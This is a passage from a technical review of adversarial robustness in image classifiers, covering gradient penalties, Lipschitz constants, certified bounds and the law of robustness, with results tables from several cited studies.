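Replacing ReLU with GeLU raised robust accuracy by 23 points under the penalty and by 1 point under adversarial training. This is probably because the input gradient of a ReLU network jumps when a weight change switches a unit on or off. Backpropagation treats the slope of each ReLU as fixed, so the optimiser gets no information about these jumps. Adversarial training avoids the problem because its loss depends on the network's outputs, which change continuously with the weights.

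Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also found that the penalty needs an adaptive optimiser, such as Adam, and a low initial learning rate of about 10⁻⁵. Without them, performance collapsed even on smooth networks, because the gradient norm changes drastically at the start of training.

These conditions help explain the gradient penalty's poor results in Yang and colleagues' experiments. Those experiments used Wide-ResNets, which normally contain ReLUs, and a perturbation budget twice as large, which makes the first-order approximation less accurate. The budget cannot be the whole explanation, because on Restricted ImageNet it was only a third of 4/255 and the penalty still reached just 75% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training.

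### Gradient size in vulnerable and robust networks

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also measured the ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient at 10,000 clean ImageNet validation images, using networks from public collections. Each norm is a lower bound on the loss's local Lipschitz constant around that image.

| Network | Training | AutoAttack accuracy | Average gradient norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 0.00 | 3,013 |
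| ResNet-50 | Adversarial | 34.96 | 56.82 |
| Swin-B | Ordinary | 0.00 | 3,892 |
| Swin-B | Adversarial | 56.16 | 37.42 |
| Swin-L | Ordinary | 0.00 | 2,408 |
| Swin-L | Adversarial | 59.56 | 33.73 |

Adversarial training reduced the gradient by a factor of 50 to 100. The three robust networks follow the expected order, but this is weak evidence for a ranking because there are only three and their architectures differ.

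In the adversarially trained Swin-B, the gradient norm averaged 10.96 at images where ten-step PGD failed and 75.90 where it succeeded. Confidence accounts for part of this difference. The network misclassified 23% of the images before any attack and 41% after PGD, so more than half of the images where PGD succeeded were probably misclassified already, with high error probabilities and therefore larger gradients.

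The ordinary ResNet-50 shows that a small gradient can be misleading. Ten-step PGD failed on about 25 of the 10,000 images (0.25%), and the average gradient norm there was 0.03, nearly 400 times smaller than at the images where PGD failed on the adversarially trained ResNet-50. Yet AutoAttack succeeded on every image. The ordinary network was probably so confident at the images where PGD failed that its loss gradient had almost vanished.

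Gradient size also does not show which of the two robust training methods produces the more robust network. Raising the penalty's weight to 1.4 increased the Swin-B's AutoAttack accuracy to 52.48%, still 3.64 points below adversarial training. Yet Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues report that the adversarially trained network's gradients were slightly larger on average. The penalised network had many small gradients at images it misclassified, whereas the adversarially trained network had mostly large gradients at the images it misclassified. The penalty applies to every image, so it can flatten the loss around a wrong prediction without improving accuracy.

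They also trained a network with a penalty on only the gradient's direction, which aligned the gradient of a class score with the edges in the image. The network reached 35.02% accuracy under AutoAttack. The training did not require the gradient to shrink, though it may have done so as a side effect.

### A test across 1,344 networks

In *Fantastic Robustness Measures* (2023), Kim, Park and colleagues tested the gradient at adversarial examples as a predictor of robustness. They trained 1,344 networks on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, varying the architecture, the training method (ordinary training, adversarial training, TRADES or MART), the number of attack steps (one or ten), the optimiser, the batch size, data augmentation, extra data and early stopping.

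For each network, they averaged the Euclidean norm of the loss gradient over the training images, once at the clean images and once at adversarial examples from ten-step PGD. They also used PGD to compute the same kind of logit ratio as Yang and colleagues, so this ratio is also a lower estimate.

They compared these measures with robust accuracy on test images using Kendall's rank correlation τ, which is 1 if two quantities rank the networks in the same order and −1 if they rank them in reverse order. The second column of results concerns the robust generalisation gap, which is robust accuracy on training images minus that on test images.

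| Measure on training images | τ with test robust accuracy | τ with generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm, clean images | −0.17 | −0.42 |
| Gradient norm, PGD examples | −0.38 | −0.34 |
| Largest logit ratio found | −0.40 | −0.23 |
| Cross-entropy, PGD examples | −0.58 | −0.78 |

If there are no ties, a τ of −0.38 means the network with the smaller gradient at PGD examples was the more robust one in 69% of pairs. The figure for clean images is about 58%. The gradient at adversarial examples therefore carries some information about robustness, and more than the gradient at clean images, which supports Wang and colleagues' choice of input. The loss at the same PGD examples was a better predictor, correctly identifying the more robust network in 79% of pairs, and adversarial training already computes a loss of this kind.

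The relationship was strongest in pairs of networks that differed only in the number of attack steps used in training. In nearly nine out of ten of these pairs, the network with the smaller gradient at PGD examples was more robust. Catastrophic overfitting in some of the networks trained with one-step attacks may explain part of this.

When Kim and colleagues fixed the number of steps and varied everything else, the average τ was −0.29 with a standard deviation of 0.34, so the correlation must have been close to zero or positive in at least one group. When they fixed the training method instead, τ was still −0.41, so differences between the loss functions do not seem to cause the overall correlation. They also fitted linear regressions to the more robust networks, and the one that included this gradient explained only 16% of the variance in test robust accuracy.

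Networks with larger gradients on their training images tended to have smaller generalisation gaps, and Kim and colleagues warn against assuming that a lower gradient norm is better. Memorisation may explain this, because confidence on the training images shrinks the gradients there without making the network more robust on new images. Some of the networks reached 100% robust accuracy on training images, but none exceeded about 65% on test images. The correlation between gradients on clean images and the gap also held for more than 100 public networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

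The two columns of the table are compatible because a network with a small gradient at its adversarial examples can be more robust than another network on test images and still have a larger gap between training and test robustness, if its advantage on training images is even larger.

Kim and colleagues did not test the gradient sum l_X exactly. They used the Euclidean norm, fixed weights and a ten-step attack, while l_X sums ℓ1 norms of gradients computed as the weights change, often with weaker attacks. They also compared networks from separate runs rather than successive epochs of one run. Because AutoAttack would have taken at least a year of computation, they measured robust accuracy with PGD. On 30 public CIFAR-10 networks, the gap measured with AutoAttack was almost a linear function of the gap measured with PGD, with two exceptions.

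### Curvature and gradient direction

*Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* reports that adversarial training also significantly decreases the curvature of the loss with respect to the input. It then reports that penalising curvature directly, without adversarial training, gives robustness on a par with adversarial training. This second result shows that lowering curvature can produce robustness, which the decrease alone does not show.

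Curvature measurements, like slope measurements, depend on confidence. The earlier logistic model with margin 2 and ‖w‖₁ = 10 has a local curvature of 10.5 at the clean input. Multiplying its weights by 4 lowers that curvature to 0.54 without changing any prediction. Larger logits can therefore reduce curvature at clean images, but they cannot explain a genuine gain in robust accuracy.

The gradient's direction is less sensitive to scale, and in the logistic model it does not depend on scale at all. *The Scissors Effect* (2026) averages the cosine similarity between the loss gradient at each clean image and the gradients at slightly perturbed copies. The average was 0.98 to 1.00 for robust networks, 0.85 for an ordinary ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and 0.64 for an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The ImageNet tests used 200 images and five random perturbations of each, with a standard deviation of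 1/255 per pixel value.

When two gradients have a cosine of 0.64, the change from one to the other is at least 77% of the first gradient's length. With a cosine of 0.98, the minimum is 20%. Ordinary networks also have much larger gradients than adversarially trained ones, so the absolute changes probably differ by far more than these percentages do. This is indirect evidence that adversarially trained networks have lower curvature around the clean images. But the perturbations were random, so the loss could still curve sharply in the direction of an attack.

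*Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) finds that activation functions with low curvature, even non-smooth ones, largely prevent robust overfitting, the gradual decline in robust accuracy. This result concerns how well robustness carries over to test images, so it complements the finding of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, who used smooth activations to make a gradient penalty trainable.

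### Certified local bounds

A certified upper bound limits how steep the network can be anywhere in the ball, which a measured gradient or ratio cannot do. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, compute such bounds for feedforward networks in the Euclidean norm. They build on LipSDP, a 2019 method that assumes only that each activation's slope lies between two limits. LipSDP solves a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimisation problem over matrices, to find a bound that holds for any activation functions whose slopes stay within those limits.

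The slope of a sigmoid unit ranges from 0 to 0.25 over all possible inputs. If the network's inputs are restricted to a small ball, the unit's own input might stay between 2 and 3, where its slope is between 0.045 and 0.105. A ReLU whose input stays positive has slope exactly 1. Xu and Sivaranjani tighten these limits for each unit one layer at a time, passing the information from each layer to the next. This replaces one large optimisation problem with a series of small ones, so the computation grows only linearly with depth.

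The upper bounds on the local Lipschitz constant were much tighter than global ones. For very small balls, they were close to the norm of the Jacobian at the centre, which is a lower bound on the local constant. Together, the two bounds determine the constant almost exactly in those cases.

Xu and Sivaranjani also compared an ordinary network with a robustly trained one, which had smaller certified bounds at every radius they tested. But they trained the robust network with a penalty on the Jacobian, which targets the slope directly, so the comparison does not show that adversarial training has the same effect.

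The choice of norm also makes the method harder to apply to Wang and colleagues' networks. For an image with 3,072 entries, a bound of K on the Euclidean Lipschitz constant guarantees only that the ℓ∞ constant is at most about 55K. A Euclidean ball also needs a radius of 1.74 to contain every ℓ∞ perturbation of size 8/255, and the limits on each unit's slope loosen as the ball grows.

Other local methods use the structure of ReLU networks. Luo and colleagues describe Fast-Lip as bounding the gradient norm by tracking which ReLUs can switch on or off. *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) cites work in which clipping each ReLU at a trainable upper limit tightened the local bound and improved certified robustness. A unit whose input stays above its limit throughout the ball has slope zero, so it adds nothing to the network's slope there.

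Training can also encourage a small Lipschitz constant without guaranteeing one. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) penalises a network whenever its output changes too fast between a training point and a random neighbour. For every target constant up to 0.224, some violations remained at the end of training. The paper also reports the average ratio of output change to input change over these pairs, but does not claim a certified radius from it.

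Some networks are designed to have a known Lipschitz constant L. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of ten years of such designs, gives their certified Euclidean radius as the margin divided by √2·L. According to the review, a network with L = 1 can still have certified radii close to zero if training ignores the margin. Similarly, the gradient-penalised network in Yang and colleagues' experiments had a low slope, but this gave limited protection.

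Chiron and colleagues point out that accuracy under attack is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, because the attack may miss a successful perturbation, while certified accuracy is a lower bound. For the adversarially trained image networks in these studies, the published results give only an upper bound on robust accuracy and a lower estimate of the slope, both of which could make the networks look more robust than they are.

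## Limits set by the data and the size of the network

A classifier has to change its scores somewhere between images of different classes, so training can lower its Lipschitz constant only so far. This limit doesn't apply to gradients at adversarial examples, because the scores can change outside the ε-balls that attacks search. Other lower bounds on the constant depend on how many parameters the network has and how closely it fits noisy labels.

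### Images of different classes

Let u and v be images of classes a and b at ℓ∞ distance D from each other, and let g be the logit of class a minus the logit of class b. If the network classifies both images correctly with a margin of at least m, then g(u) ≥ m and g(v) ≤ −m. The score difference changes by at least 2m over a distance D, so

Lip(g) ≥ 2m/D.

Now suppose that the margin must hold throughout both ε-balls, with ε below D/2. On the segment from u to v, the last point in the ball around u and the first point in the ball around v are only D − 2ε apart. The score difference still has to fall from m to −m between them, so

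Lip(g) ≥ 2m/(D − 2ε).

With m = 1, D = 0.4 and ε = 8/255, the lower bound rises from 5 to 5.9.

Two functions of a single input, with u at 0 and v at 0.4, show how this can happen. The first falls in a straight line from 1 at u to −1 at v, so its slope has size 5. The second stays at 1 up to 8/255, falls in a straight line to −1 at 0.4 − 8/255, and stays there. Its slope is 0 within 8/255 of u or v and has size 5.9 in between. Training that turned the first function into the second would lower the size of the gradient at every adversarial example from 5 to 0 and raise the global Lipschitz constant by 19%. Both functions change sign at 0.2, so no prediction would change.

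The studies in which adversarial training lowered local Lipschitz constants therefore don't show how it affected the global constant. Gradients inside the balls are not enough to determine this, because the steep part of the function lies outside them.

The bound is compatible with robustness. Rearranged, it gives m/Lip(g) ≤ D/2, so when both images have margin m, the global constant can certify a radius of at most half the distance between them. For D = 0.4, this limit is 0.2, more than six times 8/255.

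### The Lipschitz constant of a dataset

Finlay, Oberman and Abbasi (2018), in *Improved Robustness to Adversarial Examples Using Lipschitz Regularization of the Loss*, computed a lower bound of this kind for whole training sets. They measured the distance between inputs in the Euclidean norm and the distance between labels as the largest difference in any entry. If each label is a vector with a 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere, any two different labels are at distance 1. The Lipschitz constant of the data is then 1 divided by the distance between the two closest images of different classes.

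The CIFAR-10 training data has a Lipschitz constant of 0.36, so the closest two images with different labels are about 2.75 apart. An extension theorem from 1945 guarantees that some function defined on all inputs matches every training label and has the same constant. Finlay, Oberman and Abbasi add that a given network architecture may be unable to represent this function.

The table compares the data with ResNeXt-34 networks. The regularised network uses adversarial training, a penalty on the largest loss gradient in each mini-batch, and a layer that limits the size of the logits. Each network's slope is the largest Jacobian norm across the test images, so it is a lower bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. The distance is the median Euclidean length of the perturbations that caused a misclassification.

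| | CIFAR-10 slope | CIFAR-10 distance | CIFAR-100 slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 0.36 | – | 1.25 |
| Undefended network | 13.70 | 0.09 | 1.89 |
| Adversarial training, FGSM | 6.27 | 0.18 | 0.71 |
| Adversarial training, Euclidean | 5.22 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| Regularised network | 1.32 | 0.56 | 0.35 |

On CIFAR-10, the less steep networks were more robust. The undefended network was at least 38 times as steep as the data require, and the regularised one at least 3.6 times. But the regularised network still misclassified 64% of the test images under ℓ∞ attacks of size 8/255, so having a slope close to the minimum the data require did not make it very robust to attacks of this size.

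The network slopes appear to be slopes of the softmax probabilities, not the logits. The undefended network's largest loss gradient was 85.21, but logits with a slope of 13.70 could produce a loss gradient of at most twice that slope, or 27.4. Like the loss gradient, the slopes of the probabilities depend on the network's confidence. The minimum is 0.36 only for a function that gives every true class a probability of exactly 1. If 0.9 is enough, the probabilities have to change by only 0.8 between the closest pair, and the minimum falls to 0.29.

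On CIFAR-100, the largest measured slope of three of the four networks is below 1.25, the slope needed to fit the closest pair of training images with high confidence. Either these networks did not fit that pair with high confidence, or they were much steeper between the two images than at any test image. If the regularised network did fit the pair, its largest measured slope was too low by a factor of about 3.5.

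### The law of robustness

The data alone do not require a steep function, but a network with too few parameters may be unable to fit them without one. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove a lower bound that depends on the number of parameters p, the number of training examples n and the input dimension d. They make three assumptions:

1. The parameters are at most polynomially large in n and d, and the network's output is a Lipschitz function of them.
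2. The inputs come from a distribution that satisfies isoperimetry, or from a mixture of such distributions.
3. The labels lie between −1 and 1 and contain noise, with an average variance of σ² > 0 once the input is known.

Isoperimetry means that a function with a small Lipschitz constant stays close to its average at almost every input. Formally, every bounded Lipschitz function f satisfies

P(|f(x) − E f| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−d t² / (2c Lip(f)²))

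for a constant c. High-dimensional Gaussians and uniform distributions on spheres have this property when scaled so that inputs have a length of about 1.

The theorem states that, with high probability over the training data, every network whose mean squared training error is at most σ² − τ has

Lip(f) ≥ (τ/σ) √(nd/p),

up to constant and logarithmic factors. Here Lip is the global constant in the Euclidean norm. The ℓ1 norm of a gradient is never smaller than its Euclidean norm, so the same lower bound holds for the ℓ∞ constant, though it may be far from tight.

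The proof begins with a fixed function with Lipschitz constant λ and random labels of +1 and −1. The function's average cannot be close to both labels, so fitting at least one of them requires values far from the average. By isoperimetry, the function takes such a value at a random input with probability at most about exp(−d/λ²). Since each label appears on a constant fraction of the examples, the function fits all n examples with probability at most about exp(−nd/λ²).

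For a collection of N functions, the chance that any of them fits is at most N times the chance for a single function. This is tiny unless log N is at least about nd/λ², so λ has to be at least about √(nd/log N). A network with p bounded parameters can represent infinitely many functions, but rounding each parameter to a fine grid leaves a finite collection with log N equal to p up to logarithmic factors.

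For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, nd is about 154 million. Without the constants, the logarithms and the factor τ/σ, the bound is 3.9 for a network with 10 million parameters and 2.0 for one with 40 million. It falls to 1 at 154 million parameters, whereas fitting n labels takes only about n parameters. These figures illustrate how the bound scales. They are not actual limits for CIFAR-10 networks, because real images need not satisfy the assumptions and their effective dimension is probably far below 3,072.

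Bubeck and Sellke make a similar comparison, which they call highly speculative. In earlier experiments on handwritten digits, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at 3 million. They assume that the digits have an effective dimension of 15 to 150, in which case the law predicts that a robust network needs 1 to 10 million parameters. For ImageNet, they predict at least 10 to 100 billion parameters, whereas the robustly trained networks of the time had 100 million to 1 billion.

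The law depends on the number of parameters as well as on the separation of the data. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are far apart, so any labels can be fitted by a function with a Lipschitz constant of order 1. Bubeck and Sellke construct one by placing a smooth bump at each training input, which uses n(d + 1) parameters. With fewer parameters, they first project the inputs onto a smaller space. This brings the points closer together and gives a constant of order √(nd/p), so the law is nearly the best possible.

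Isoperimetry provides the factor d. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) compares it with Hoeffding's inequality, a concentration bound that applies to averages of bounded quantities and does not depend on slope. Isoperimetry gives the stronger result only if the Lipschitz constant is below √(d/c), which is about 55 for d = 3,072 and c = 1.

### What the law leaves open

A large network can satisfy the law and still have a large Lipschitz constant. Geuchen, Stöger and colleagues (2023), in *Upper and Lower Bounds for the Lipschitz Constant of Random Neural Networks*, point out that the law's lower bound tends to zero as the number of parameters grows, so it does not show that overparameterised networks are robust. Extra parameters make a fit with a smaller Lipschitz constant possible, but they do not guarantee that training will produce one.

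The theorem covers every fit with an error below the noise level, so Geuchen and colleagues go too far when they write that the law no longer applies once the fit is imperfect. The law stops applying when the error is above that level, which is why Bubeck and Sellke suggest early stopping as a way around it. They cite experiments in which stopping adversarial training early improved robustness.

The law also sets no minimum for the average gradient. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit the data while its expected squared gradient norm is exponentially small. The law bounds only the largest gradient, which may occur in a region that the data almost never reach. The gradients used to compute l_X can therefore be well below that bound.

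### Two-layer networks with unbounded weights

The law began as a conjecture about two-layer networks. In *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layers Neural Networks*, Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2021) conjectured that for most datasets, any such network with k neurons that fits n examples perfectly has a Lipschitz constant of at least order √(n/k). Keeping the constant at order 1 would then require roughly one neuron per example. Fitting the data with no limit on the constant takes only about n/d neurons, where d is the input dimension, according to *A Law of Robustness for Weight-bounded Neural Networks* (2021).

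A two-layer network with k neurons has about kd parameters, so Bubeck and Sellke's formula gives the same √(n/k). But their proof requires bounded weights, while the conjecture allows weights of any size. They also construct three-layer networks with unbounded weights that violate the law, so a proof of the conjecture has to use a property specific to two-layer networks.

An early partial result replaced the Lipschitz constant with the sum over neurons of |vⱼ|‖wⱼ‖₂, where wⱼ and vⱼ are a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights. *Fundamental tradeoffs between memorization and robustness in random features* (2021) objects that this sum is only an upper bound on the constant, so proving that the sum is large does not prove that the constant is large.

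Shmalo (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights*, proves the conjecture up to one logarithmic factor for ReLU and other continuous piecewise-linear activations. The proof uses the fact that each ReLU has a kink along a flat surface. At a typical point of that surface, no other ReLU has a kink that could cancel the jump in slope. A function with Lipschitz constant λ has slope at most λ in size, so its slope can jump by at most 2λ. The constant therefore limits the strength of every kink, however large the original weights are, and this leaves few enough functions for a counting argument like Bubeck and Sellke's. The version without the logarithmic factor is still open, as is the general case of other activations.

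### Adversarial training on hard images

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, extend the law to networks trained on adversarial examples. Their theorem covers two classes with labels +1 and −1 and networks with outputs between −1 and 1. Let C be the mean squared error on the adversarial training examples. Let h be a number such that, within the ε-ball around every training image, an attacker can move the output by at least h in either direction. (Liu and colleagues take the smallest such value over all networks with an adversarial error of at most C.) If

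γ = σ² + h² − C

is positive, then for a network with many parameters the bound is approximately

Lip(f) ≥ (γ/128) √(nd / (c p log(4WJ/γ))).

Here W limits the size of the parameter set and J limits how fast the output changes with the parameters.

The term h² arises because the worst attack moves the output away from the label by at least h. An image with clean error e therefore has a squared adversarial error of at least (|e| + h)², which is at least e² + h². The mean squared error on the clean images is then at most C − h², or σ² − γ. This is at least γ below the noise level, so the original law applies with τ = γ.

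Liu and colleagues conclude that vulnerability grows as label noise and the attack budget increase and as the adversarial training error falls. The theorem shows only that a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant grows, and the constant could be far above that bound throughout training. The dependence on the budget is also uncertain. The second function in the example with u and v is flat inside both balls, so if the network can represent such a function, h is 0 for every budget that fits within the flat parts.

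The bound is also very small. Since γ cannot exceed 1, the bound is at most 0.014 for a network with 10 million parameters trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, even if c and the logarithm are both 1. The theorem applies only if the network fits its adversarial examples closely, and the low training accuracy in the 2021 paper on gradient-guided training suggests that the networks in that paper did not.

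To test the prediction, Liu and colleagues ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by their average adversarial loss over training. They trained ResNet-18 networks on the easiest 10,000 images, a random 10,000 and the hardest 10,000. Some of the hardest images were ambiguous or had wrong labels. The table gives estimated upper bounds on the Lipschitz constant, in units of 10,000, for three ℓ∞ training budgets.

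| Training images | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 5.91 | 6.06 | 14.54 |
| Random | 28.98 | 79.96 | 93.63 |
| Hardest | 72.42 | 117.60 | 567.24 |

Harder images gave larger upper bounds at every budget. At 8/255, the bound for the hardest images was 39 times the bound for the easiest. Harder images also gave larger bounds with Euclidean attacks, but a larger budget did not always give a larger bound. The upper bound also rose during training in all three ℓ∞ runs at 8/255, fastest for the hardest images.

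These measurements fit the theorem's prediction, but they are weak evidence for it. They are upper bounds, which can rise while the true constant falls, and they are more than a million times larger than the theorem's lower bound. Growing logits would also raise them without changing which classes the network predicts. The results don't contradict the finding that adversarially trained networks are less steep near the data than ordinary ones, because Liu and colleagues compared adversarially trained networks with each other and over time, using bounds that cover all inputs.

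The accuracy results show more directly that fitting hard examples can harm robustness on new images, whether or not the Lipschitz constant is the cause. When networks were PGD-trained on the random images, robust test accuracy declined late in training. It did not decline when they were trained on the easiest images, and training on the hardest images failed.

### Random networks and training close to initialisation

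Before training, a network's steepness depends on its architecture and its random weights. Geuchen and colleagues study ReLU networks with a version of He initialisation, which scales the random weights so that signals keep their size from layer to layer. With one hidden layer, the Euclidean Lipschitz constant is of order √d with high probability. For deeper networks of sufficient width, they prove a lower bound of √d/4, but their upper bound grows exponentially with depth.

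*Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (Dirksen, Finke and colleagues, 2025) closes most of this gap and covers other norms. For wide networks with H hidden layers and no biases, the Euclidean constant is of order √(d ln(eH)) and the ℓ∞ constant is of order d√(ln(eH)). The upper and lower bounds differ only by a constant factor. With biases, the lower bounds still hold, but the upper bounds are looser.

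Their first lower bound uses the gradient at a single fixed input. For ℓ∞ perturbations, the ℓ1 norm of this gradient matches the upper bound except for the factor √(ln(eH)), which is about 1.8 for ten hidden layers. To recover this factor, they use difference quotients between nearby pairs of points. In a wide random network, then, almost any input gives a good estimate of the ℓ∞ constant without an attack. Training removes this uniformity, so the gradient norm at an arbitrary input can be far below the constant in a trained network.

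The method also depends on the norm used to measure the perturbation. For the ℓ1 norm, the dual norm of the gradient is its largest entry in absolute value. If the gradient is roughly modeled as a vector of 3,072 independent standard normal numbers, that entry is about 4. The true constant is of order √d, which is about 55, so the lower bound from one gradient is far too small.

Under the usual He initialisation, all these constants are smaller by a factor of √d. For fixed depth, the ℓ∞ constant is then of order √d, matching the growth that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved for the loss gradient.

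These bounds limit adversarial training only if the weights stay close to their starting values. Wang, Ullah and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, study two-layer ReLU networks in which each neuron's incoming weights move at most a constant divided by the square root of the width. At any given input of length 1 in d dimensions, with high probability, the gradient's Euclidean norm is at least √d/4 for all such networks at once. The output stays of order 1, so a gradient step with a length of order 1/√d is enough to change the predicted class. The result does not depend on the training algorithm, so it covers adversarial training that keeps the weights within the same distance.

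The proof that the perturbation changes the predicted class requires a width of at least d^2.4 and at most a constant times exp(d^0.24). If that constant is 1, no width satisfies both conditions until d reaches about 3 million. The lower bound on the gradient needs much weaker conditions. In experiments on trained networks, perturbations of the predicted size did change the predictions, and robust accuracy rose when the weights could move farther from their starting values.
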